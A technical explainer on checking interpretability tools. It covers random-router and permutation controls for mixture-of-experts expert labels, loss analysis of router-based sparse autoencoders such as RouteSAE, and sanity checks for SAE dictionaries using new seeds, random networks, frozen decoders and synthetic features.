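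An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the real first expert accounts for 80% of an activation, and the real second expert accounts for 10% of the remainder. In the matched route, a less suitable first expert accounts for only 40%. This leaves a remainder that is easier to account for, and the control second expert accounts for 15% of it. The real second expert looks worse than the control, even though the control might account for only 5% if it had to follow the real first expert.

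Tian and colleagues also found that experts that run together overlap considerably in the activations they receive. The real preceding experts reduced the selected expert's lead over the strongest unselected expert in all 39 cases. Adding the next selected expert still improved the model's predictions in 24 of those cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Experts that overlap in this way can therefore still compute different things.

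### Match the control to the label

How often an expert runs is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Engmann and colleagues tested four routing and activation statistics at five layers in each of three models. None reliably predicted which of a token's active experts would raise the loss more when removed, though the intervals were wide enough to allow small effects.

Removing experts gives better evidence, but the result still depends on the test. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose 16 experts for each of six supposed specialities before removing any. A group passed if removing it affected its own speciality more than removing random groups of 16 did, and affected every other speciality at most a third as much. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. Removing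 it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, above the threshold of 0.64 set by the random groups, while the loss on English rose by 0.43. The mathematics group looked selective when they measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but removing it also lowered accuracy on general reasoning questions. The random groups matched the real ones in size but not in how much Arabic text they handled, so part of the Arabic effect may reflect the amount of computation removed.

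Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses eight per token, so that an even split gives each expert 12.5% of the tokens. A researcher finds that expert 17 runs on 40% of chemistry tokens and labels it "chemistry". Three checks would test the label:

1. Run the same activations through routers with random rows, with biases that reproduce the real loads, and record the largest share of chemistry tokens that any of the 64 experts receives. If it often reaches 40%, the geometry of chemistry text is enough to explain the label.
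2. On chemistry tokens where expert 17 runs, compare removing it with removing another active expert of similar weight, leaving the rest of the route unchanged.
3. Repeat the removal on other subjects and on a second corpus, with the threshold for selectivity fixed beforehand.

The first check shows whether the router separates chemistry more sharply than a random one would. The second shows whether expert 17 matters more to predictions on chemistry text than a comparable expert does. Only the third can show whether expert 17 matters mainly for chemistry, and the cluster counts in *RouterInterp* suggest that few experts would pass that check.

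## Check a router that belongs to the tool

A researcher has to work out what a tool's loss rewards before interpreting its router's choices as facts about the studied model. In at least one published design, the router can lower the loss without choosing better layers or improving the dictionary.

### One layer for each token

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads a single layer, so it can miss features that are strong only in other layers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed RouteSAE in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. It covers several layers with one shared dictionary and uses a router to pick a layer for each token. They applied it to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small 16-layer language model from Meta, and had the router choose among layers 3 to 11, counting from 0.

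1. The router adds up the token's activations from all nine layers, v = Σ xᵢ, and multiplies the sum by a trained matrix W with one row per layer. This gives each layer a score αᵢ.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the router picks the layer with the highest one. Call that probability p and that layer's activation x.
3. The SAE receives px, the activation multiplied by the probability. It computes z = TopK(W_enc(px − b)) and reconstructs px as W_dec z + b, where b is a trained offset.
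4. Training adjusts the router and the SAE together to minimise ‖px − (W_dec z + b)‖².

Multiplying by p gives the router a gradient. A tiny change in the scores usually does not change which layer is chosen, so without p the loss would not change either.

During training, the router's weights for the nine layers formed a rough U, high in the shallow and deep layers and low in the middle. Shi and colleagues link this to earlier work, which found that low-level features, such as the sense of a single word, peaked in shallow layers, while high-level features, such as sentence patterns, grew stronger with depth. Shi and colleagues describe the router's probability for each layer as the likelihood that activation strength peaks there. Their examples fit this reading. Latents for units of weight and for the Olympics came from layers 3 and 4, and latents for "more X than Y" and for phrases such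 as "do my best" came from layers 10 and 11.

One difficulty is that a token has many features at once. At the sparsity level Shi and colleagues use for their main results, 64 latents are active on each token. Some may be low-level and others high-level, and a single layer can't be the peak for all of them.

### How the router can lower its own loss

The following derivation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's equations. Set the offset b to zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number p multiplies every encoder output by p. This doesn't change their order, so the Top-K rule keeps the same latents, each p times as large. The reconstruction is then px̂, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the unscaled activation x, and

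loss = ‖px − px̂‖² = p²‖x − x̂‖².

The first factor depends only on how confident the router is, and the second is the ordinary reconstruction error. With nine layers, the highest probability is at least 1/9. If p falls from 0.9 to 1/9, the loss falls by a factor of (0.9 × 9)² ≈ 66, even though the router picks the same layer and the SAE uses the same latents.

The router can easily lower this loss by shrinking W. Multiplying W by a number between 0 and 1 moves the probabilities closer together but keeps the ranking of the layers, so every token still goes to the same layer. For example, if one layer has a probability of 0.9 and the other eight share the rest equally, shrinking W to a tenth of its size lowers 0.9 to about 0.16, which cuts the loss about 31-fold.

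A nonzero offset doesn't remove the incentive. If p is about the same for every token, the SAE can shrink b by the same factor, and the p² reappears.

If the SAE is held fixed and E is the ordinary error ‖x − x̂‖², the derivative of the loss is 2p²(1 − p)E with respect to the chosen layer's score, and −2p²pⱼE with respect to the score of any other layer j. The first is positive and the second negative, so each training step lowers the score of the layer the router has just picked and raises the scores of all the others. This is the reverse of the feedback loop that makes native routers collapse onto a few experts. The step doesn't depend on how well the SAE would have reconstructed any other layer, because the tool reconstructs only the chosen layer on that token.

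The one remaining difference between layers is that those with a large error lose score faster, because the push is proportional to E. Over many tokens, the router should therefore drift towards layers that the dictionary rebuilds easily. A layer where a few strong features dominate might be easy to rebuild with 64 latents, which would indirectly link the router's choice to where features peak. But a layer can also be easy to rebuild because the dictionary has already been trained on it more, and no term in the loss rewards finding the layer where a feature is strongest.

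Shi and colleagues also tried giving the SAE a weighted average of all nine layers and saw no clear benefit. The weights add up to one, so spreading them across layers doesn't in itself shrink the input, but averaging still shrinks whatever differs between the layers.

### Whether the trained router does this

Shi and colleagues don't report how p is distributed after training, so we don't know whether their router exploits the p² factor. We can't determine this from their reconstruction results either, because they report error normalised by the size of the input, and if that input is px, most of the p² cancels.

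The effect of p also depends on when the activations are normalised. The paper doesn't specify whether this happens before or after they are multiplied by p. If it happens afterwards and scales each vector to a fixed length, p drops out of the loss. The loss then doesn't push the router towards uncertainty, but the router also gets no gradient and learns nothing.

The latent values in the paper's examples, about 15 to 29, weakly suggest that p was not always close to its minimum. If normalisation gives each of the 2,048 coordinates a variance of about one, an activation has a length of about √2048 ≈ 45, and multiplying it by 1/9 leaves a length of 5. An SAE with unit-length directions could hardly use a latent value of 29 to rebuild such a short vector, since the other latents would have to cancel most of that latent's contribution. But the normalisation is a guess, and the examples include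 only latent values above 15, which favours tokens with a high p.

Anyone with the trained router could resolve this by plotting p over a sample of text. If the values cluster near 1/9, the nine scores are almost tied, so small and perhaps arbitrary differences would determine the chosen layer.

### What equal weights achieve

Shi and colleagues ran one of the controls that a tool router needs, comparing RouteSAE with a version that weights every layer equally. The normalised reconstruction error was about 0.25 with equal weights and 0.18 with the trained router. When they replaced Llama's real activation with the reconstruction, equal weights changed its predictions more than the trained router or an ordinary Top-K SAE on layer 11 did.

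The trained router therefore learned something that helps the tool. But equal weights sometimes produced more "interpretable features" than the trained router, although the number with equal weights fell faster as L0 rose. Shi and colleagues count a latent as interpretable if its value exceeds 15 in at least four of the retained contexts from 10 million tokens, so a latent can count without anyone finding a meaning for it. Multiplying by p shrinks the latents, which makes the threshold stricter on tokens where the router is unsure. Their headline result of 22.5% more features than baseline SAEs uses this count. The language model GPT-4o separately graded 100 latents sampled from each tool and gave RouteSAE an average score 22.3% higher, but it graded how consistent each latent was and did not test whether the router had chosen the right layer.

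The damage to Llama's predictions is also hard to interpret, because the layer where the substitution happens varies by token. RouteSAE did slightly less damage than the Top-K SAE on layer 11, and Shi and colleagues conclude that substitution works best where the target feature is most active. Another possible explanation is that the router tends to choose layers where an error of the same size affects the output less. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train a Top-K SAE on each of the nine layers and substitute at random layers, in the same proportions as the router's choices.

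The Top-K SAE on layer 11 had a normalised error of about 0.15, lower than RouteSAE's. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing this measure between tools with different inputs, and activations from nine layers are more varied than those from one. But if the router sent every token to layer 11, RouteSAE would be roughly equivalent to that Top-K SAE. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require using several layers or choosing the right one for each token.

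The strongest reason to doubt the U is that the layer weights depend on the dictionary's size and the number of active latents, as the paper's limitations section states. Llama is the same network whichever dictionary is trained on it. Some dependence is compatible with real structure, because a larger dictionary might have room for features from more layers, but the weights then describe Llama and the dictionary together.

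Chance is a weak explanation for the U, because nine weights in random order would put the two largest on the two end layers only once in 36 times. The chosen range is a more plausible explanation, since layers 3 and 11 are the ends of the router's range but not of the model. Routing over all 16 layers would test this. If the high weights stay near layers 3 and 11, they may reflect something in Llama, and if they move to layers 0 and 15, the range produced them.

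Because the layers share a dictionary, a researcher can also test the router directly. For each token, they can bypass the router, encode the unscaled activation from each of the nine layers, and record the layer where each latent is most active. The router's choices should match these layers more often than the same choices shuffled between tokens. The dictionary should come from a run with equal weights, since latents trained mostly on layer 11 may respond most strongly to that layer.

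### Several small dictionaries and the same features in each

Most routers in SAEs serve a different purpose, which is to save computation. In a Switch SAE, the router sends each activation to just one of the small dictionaries, called experts as in a mixture-of-experts model. If expert i has the highest probability p, the reconstruction is

x̂ = p · Eᵢ(x − b) + b,

where Eᵢ is the expert's own Top-K encoder and decoder. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a load-balancing loss.

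Here p multiplies the reconstruction but not the target, so the shortcut in RouteSAE doesn't work. If the expert's output before the multiplication is exactly x − b, the loss is (1 − p)²‖x − b‖². Lowering p from 0.9 to 1/9 raises the loss from 1% of ‖x − b‖² to 79%. The expert can make up for a low p with larger latents, but router uncertainty doesn't reduce the loss. RouteSAE could do the same by giving the SAE the unscaled activation and multiplying only its output by p. Training would then reward confident routing, though it still wouldn't directly reward choosing the layer where a feature peaks.

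A Switch SAE has a different problem because the chosen expert has to rebuild the activation alone. Any feature that occurs in all kinds of text, such as one for commas, therefore needs a latent in every expert. With 32 experts of 768 latents each, 100 such features would take up 3,200 of the 24,576 latents, and 3,100 of those would be copies.

Because of copies, counting latents overstates how many features the studied model has. Copies can also mislead a researcher about what the model distinguishes. If the router sends only computer code to expert 3, that expert's comma latent will be active only on commas in code. A researcher who reads its top examples would label it "commas in code" and might conclude that the model distinguishes these from other commas, when only the router made that distinction. Running expert 3's encoder on activations that the router sent to other experts would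 expose the mistake, because the latent would also respond to commas in novels.

In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the duplication on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. They call a latent redundant if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any other latent's, where 1 means identical directions. When only one expert was active per token, similarity was high both within and between experts. Their Switch SAE, with the 32 experts in the example above, also reconstructed ordinary web text no better than a plain Top-K SAE with 768 latents, which they attribute to the duplicate latents.

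Their remedy is to run at least two experts per token and let all the latents in those experts compete for the same limited number of places. If one active expert already has a comma latent, the other doesn't need one. They kept the number of latents available to each token at 768, using 64 experts with two active, 128 with four, or 256 with eight. At L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, the reconstruction error was 37% to 43% lower than the next-best tool's. They summarize the gains over earlier multi-expert SAEs as 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy. Most of the improvement came from activating a second expert, and adding more helped little.

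Their second change, feature scaling, splits each expert's encoder matrix into its average row and each row's deviation from that average, then multiplies the deviations by a trained factor 1 + ω. At an L0 of 16, this cut the share of redundant latents by more than half. Training could have reached the same matrix by adjusting the rows directly, so feature scaling changes only the path that training takes, not which encoders the tool can represent. The data and GPT-2 also stayed the same, so much of the redundancy must have come from how the tool was trained.

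Xu and colleagues also argue that running several experts makes them specialise. They fed 1,500 past-tense verbs through the tools and counted how often each expert ran. With one active expert, the counts were spread out, and with several, a few experts accounted for most of them. But those experts might run just as often on nouns. A comparison with 1,500 random words of similar frequency would show whether the concentration has anything to do with the past tense. Low redundancy doesn't show that the experts reflect GPT-2's own structure, since two training runs could each divide its features without duplicates but in different ways.

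### Controls for borrowed expert identities

Bistras and Johnson reuse Gemma 4's router instead of training one, but they still have to show that its choices help the dictionaries. Their controls are also a good template for testing a learned router.

NR-SAE gives each of the layer's 128 experts a dictionary of 512 latents. For each token, the frozen router selects eight dictionaries, and NR-SAE uses at most four latents from each. A token therefore has access to 4,096 of the 65,536 latents and uses at most 32. The loss compares each expert's real output with its reconstruction, after multiplying both by the router's weight for that expert. This resembles the multiplication in RouteSAE, but NR-SAE can't lower its loss by changing those weights, because the router is frozen.

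NR-SAE might do well because it stores many latents, because each token has few to choose from, or because any division into small dictionaries helps. Bistras and Johnson trained a control for each possibility. Two controls ignore which expert ran and assign dictionaries by rank, so one dictionary handles the highest-scoring expert on each token, another handles the second-highest, and so on. The last control keeps all 128 dictionaries but reshuffles which expert uses which dictionary for every text sequence. They ran each version both as an SAE on the experts' outputs and as a transcoder from the layer's input to those outputs. The last two columns give the explained variance, averaged over three seeds.

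| Version | What selects the dictionary | Latents stored | Latents available per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | The expert that ran | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank bank | The expert's rank, 1 to 8 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank bank | The expert's rank, 1 to 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Permuted identity | The expert, reshuffled for each sequence | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

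NR-SAE's lowest-scoring seed beat every control's highest-scoring seed, both at the end of training and at two earlier checkpoints. Storage alone doesn't explain this lead, because the wide rank bank stores as many latents as NR-SAE and makes more of them available per token. The rank bank makes the same number available per token as NR-SAE. The permuted version matches NR-SAE in both latents stored and latents available per token, and it also uses eight separate dictionaries per token, but none of its dictionaries can adapt to one expert.

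The largest gap is the easiest to overrate, because the permuted transcoder dictionary's score of 0.118 mostly reflects missing information. All eight experts receive the same input, so the dictionary has no information about which expert it should predict. The smallest leads, 0.038 for the SAE and 0.060 for the transcoder, are a better guide to what expert identity adds beyond storage and choice.

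Even these may partly reflect a short training run. The wide rank bank could match the smaller rank bank by leaving its extra latents unused, yet as a transcoder it scored lower (0.347 against 0.371). It evidently hadn't used its full capacity after 10 million tokens, and with longer training it might match NR-SAE too. For this reason, Bistras and Johnson describe the result as a measure of early learning.

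The architecture could also explain some of the lead, because it confines each expert's outputs to a small subspace. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes. One could estimate it by replacing the experts' weights with random ones, keeping the real router and inputs, and retraining all four versions. This would preserve the low-dimensional subspaces but remove everything the experts had learned.

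They tested one layer of one model, and they had used the evaluation text while developing an earlier version of the experiment. They reused the NR-SAE runs from that version, whose results they already knew, and trained only the controls afterwards. Explained variance doesn't measure whether the latents are interpretable. They also didn't train their own router over the same 128 dictionaries, so the experiment shows that Gemma's expert identities are useful, but not that they are more useful than a learned division would be.

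### Replace the router and retrain

For a learned router, three replacements address different explanations of its success.

| Replacement | How to build it | What a lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Pick a layer or dictionary at random for each token, all equally likely | Uneven or informed routing helps the tool |
| Frozen random | Give the router random weights that never change, and adjust the scores with fixed offsets to match the trained router's loads | Learning the division helps beyond what the geometry of the activations provides |
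| Permuted | Shuffle the trained router's choices between tokens, or renumber the dictionaries for each text | It matters which tokens go where, and not just how many |

The rest of the tool has to be retrained from scratch with each replacement router. The original dictionary was not trained on the activations that a different router would send it, so swapping routers after training would make any replacement look bad. All versions also need the same target, not multiplied by p. For a tool like RouteSAE, the error should be reported for each layer, since a router could otherwise lower the average error by avoiding difficult layers.

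Some replacement routers can't test some claims. A uniform router has flat layer weights by construction, and shuffling choices between tokens leaves the layer weights unchanged, so neither can test whether a U shape in those weights comes from the tool. Frozen random routers can test this if the offsets that match the loads are left out. A researcher would draw many of these routers and count how often a U appears. For a claim that one dictionary specialises in code, frozen random routers with matched loads are the most demanding comparison, because even an untrained linear router tends to send similar activations to the same dictionary.

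Training the router again with new seeds tests whether it divides tokens the same way each time. Layers keep their names between runs, so a researcher can measure the fraction of tokens that go to the same layer in both runs. That fraction should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which is found by multiplying the two runs' shares for each layer and adding the products. If both runs send 30% of tokens to layer 3, 30% to layer 11, and the rest evenly to the other seven, they would agree on about 20% of tokens by chance. Dictionaries have no fixed names, so the researcher has to match them between runs on one sample of text and measure agreement on another. Even when the runs agree, the division can come from the tool's loss, which is the same in every run, rather than from the model.

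The remaining check is to change the settings that a person chose: the number of active latents, the number and size of dictionaries, the range of layers, and the weight of the load-balancing loss. If a "code" dictionary appears only when the load-balancing weight is high, the loss may have created it by splitting a larger group to even out the loads. If that dictionary splits into Python and JavaScript when the number of dictionaries doubles, the boundary around code may be real, but the number of groups is arbitrary. If halving the number of active latents moves most tokens from layer 11 to layer 3, the layer weights can't by themselves support a claim about where Llama's features are strongest.

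## Test a sparse dictionary with new seeds, random networks and frozen parts

An ordinary SAE without a router also needs testing, because its dictionary is learned too. Its loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, or only the first term in the Top-K version. Neither term compares a latent with anything the studied model computes. Researchers can check for artifacts by changing the SAE's seed, randomising the studied model's weights, or freezing part of the SAE.

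### How the loss distorts a latent

Suppose a model uses direction a for words that start with L and direction c for "lion", so its activation on "lion" is a + c. If the directions are perpendicular and have unit length, a dictionary with one latent for each needs two active latents, and its penalty is 2. A dictionary with a latent along a + c reconstructs the same activation with one active latent and a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower when the "starts with L" latent is inactive on "lion". Researchers call this "feature absorption". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes it with the same example.

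Feature hedging happens when a dictionary has too few latents to give each correlated feature its own. Suppose feature b is present in half the cases where feature a is, and the SAE has one latent for both. Ignoring offsets, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error has a cosine of 0.85 with a and 0.53 with b, so the latent blends the two. The reconstruction term causes this even without a sparsity penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) associates absorption with feature hierarchies and hedging with features that tend to occur together.

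### Train the dictionary again

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-K SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seed. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them one to one across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent.

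Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than Top-K SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Latents that don't recur across runs can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could predict where the latent was active with a score of 0.865, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it.

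In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own activation threshold.

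| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-K | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE has the worst reconstruction. Stability alone doesn't show that a dictionary reflects the model, since a tool that returned the same dictionary for every model would be perfectly stable. More training improves stability only up to a point. With the Top-K SAE, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

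Settings can matter even more than the type of SAE. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several Top-K SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds each and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, only 21% of latents were active often enough to analyse, but even among these only about 16% were stable.

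A seed test also requires seeds that differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed. *Archetypal SAEs*, which tie dictionary directions to the training data, may be a similar case, because *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent gain in stability to shared initialisation.

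### Predict stability from a single run

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict a latent's stability from a single dictionary. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours. It predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the latent is active. Combining six statistics raised the AUROC to 0.869. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

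A control experiment rotated the other run's dictionary at random to test whether crowded latents are simply more likely to have a match nearby. The rotation preserves the dictionary's crowding but destroys any real correspondence. After it, no latent had a match above 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Real matches were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

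The prediction is useful for choosing which latents to examine, but it doesn't replace retraining. The Pythia predictor scored 0.772 on GPT-2 with the statistics rescaled for the new model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling.

### What unstable latents can still reveal

Unstable latents matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are less active, and this still harmed predictions much less than removing the stable ones. The word "substring" also appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

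But an unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane but divided it differently.

They suggest that GPT-2's unstable latents behave similarly, because the main directions these latents span in one run also describe the unstable latents from other runs well. But the effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768, or about 450 to 500, and agreement on such a large region is weak evidence about the concepts in it.

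A finding about the whole network may be more reproducible than the latents behind it. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of how concentrated causal effects are was stable across separately trained networks. A researcher making a claim about the whole network should rerun the full analysis with new SAE seeds and compare the conclusions as well as the latents.

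### Run the same recipe on a random network

Seeds can't show whether a latent depends on the studied model's training. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a copy with all weights redrawn at random, with the mean and variance of each weight matrix unchanged;
- a copy with its other weights redrawn in the same way but its trained input and output embeddings intact;
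- the model's original weights from before training;
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeats.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the latent. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanation scores also separated trained from random networks, but those networks had only one layer.

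A latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain, so it can score high. In the random networks, some latents responded to "papers", "trainers" or "small". The noise control gives the same word a different vector each time, so an SAE trained on it can't learn such latents.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured token entropy,

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v),

where π(v) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v, across the examples that activate it most. A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has log 8. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy is not enough, because the noise control had it too. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and good explanations.

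They offer two hypotheses for why random networks give such good scores. The input may already be a sparse sum of features, and random layers may preserve that structure. If x = Dz + noise, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, which is also a sparse sum plus noise. Alternatively, random layers may create or strengthen sparse structure. In toy experiments, the outputs of a random MLP were about as easy to describe sparsely for Gaussian noise inputs as for sums of known features. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such an MLP. They leave open which mechanism matters more in transformers.

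The type of random network also affects the result. On several measures, the initial weights were less similar to the trained model than the redrawn weights were, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. Comparing the trained model only with its initial weights could therefore exaggerate what training contributed.

Some other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most latents no longer recurred across seeds, although explanations of the latents could still score well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs for the language model SmolLM2-135M with SAEs for a random copy and found that the trained model's dictionaries had more uneven geometry in all ten layers tested. Each comparison covers only one model.

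### Freeze part of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the studied model as it was and limited what the SAE could learn. They trained three baselines:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
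- *Frozen Encoder*: the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns the activation thresholds and output directions.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several benchmarks. Sparse probing selects the latent most associated with a concept and trains a small classifier on it alone. Causal editing transfers some latent values from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts alone.

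The abstract reports interpretability of 0.90 for full SAEs and 0.87 for the baselines, sparse probing of 0.72 and 0.69, and causal editing of 0.72 and 0.73. These numbers don't all belong to the same baseline. The 0.69 is the Frozen Decoder's and the 0.73 is the Soft-Frozen Decoder's. For interpretability, the main text gives the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88, not 0.87. The other results for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE type called BatchTopK that limits active latents per batch and not per token, were:

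| Measure | Full SAE | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the full SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, full SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines and full SAEs perform equally well.

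Noise explains some of the apparent ties. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the same benchmarks repeatedly on one fixed SAE. For sparse probing with one latent, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. A version with 113 datasets instead of five needed a difference of only 0.004, so it would be a better test of the frozen baselines.

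The causal editing score has a different problem. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts intact. One Frozen Decoder on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and did no better than guessing on probing, but still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the full SAE. This small gap means little, because even the full SAE is barely above 0.5. In the table above, the full SAE scores higher than this, and the Frozen Decoder gets only about a quarter of the full SAE's gain over 0.5.

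### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder gives the closest matches in reconstruction and causal editing, but it can learn a good deal. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction is 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can set the perpendicular part, which accounts for 36% of the squared length.

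In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, 29 times as much. Its encoder can also learn exactly when that feature is present.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out learning the feature's exact direction, but not learning a useful part of it.

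Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves about 10% of the squared length free. This closed about 62% of the gap in explained variance between the full SAE and a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions, and 75% of the gap in causal editing. They see this as evidence that an SAE can do well by making small adjustments to random directions. But the SAE may learn real features through those adjustments, and the benchmarks can't distinguish the two explanations.

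The objection doesn't apply to sparse probing with one latent, where the completely frozen decoder did better than the soft-frozen one. But even there the encoder was trained, and Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen directions to match the covariance of real activations. Those directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.67 for uniformly random ones.

They chose the limit of 0.8 because full SAEs also stay near their starting directions early on. After 10% of training, one full SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while its latents' cosines with their starting directions were still mostly around 0.8. The seed results suggest that many latents eventually move further than that. If soft-frozen latents in two runs turned as far as they could towards the same feature, the cosine between them would typically be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. About half of the latents in GPT-2's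 Top-K SAEs had matches above 0.7 in nearly every run, which soft-frozen latents could hardly achieve. Applying the seed test to full and soft-frozen SAEs on the same model would check this directly.

For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a four-step protocol:

1. Train the three baselines with the same data and hyperparameters as the new SAE. Draw the Frozen Decoder's directions to match the covariance of real activations, and start the other two baselines from uniformly random directions.
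2. Evaluate all four on every measure offered as evidence that the SAE learned meaningful features.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each measure separately and don't reduce the results to a single pass or fail.

A researcher should also report what a tool that does nothing would score, and include a stricter limit for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

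### Recover features that are known in advance

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features when the data is synthetic. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

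When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. Top-K recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (in which the first latents must also work as a smaller dictionary) recovered only 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 despite an explained variance of about 0.67.

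Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, even when the data fit its assumptions. The recovery rates may not carry over to language models. Packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions makes them overlap heavily, and Top-K's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where its frozen baselines were again competitive.

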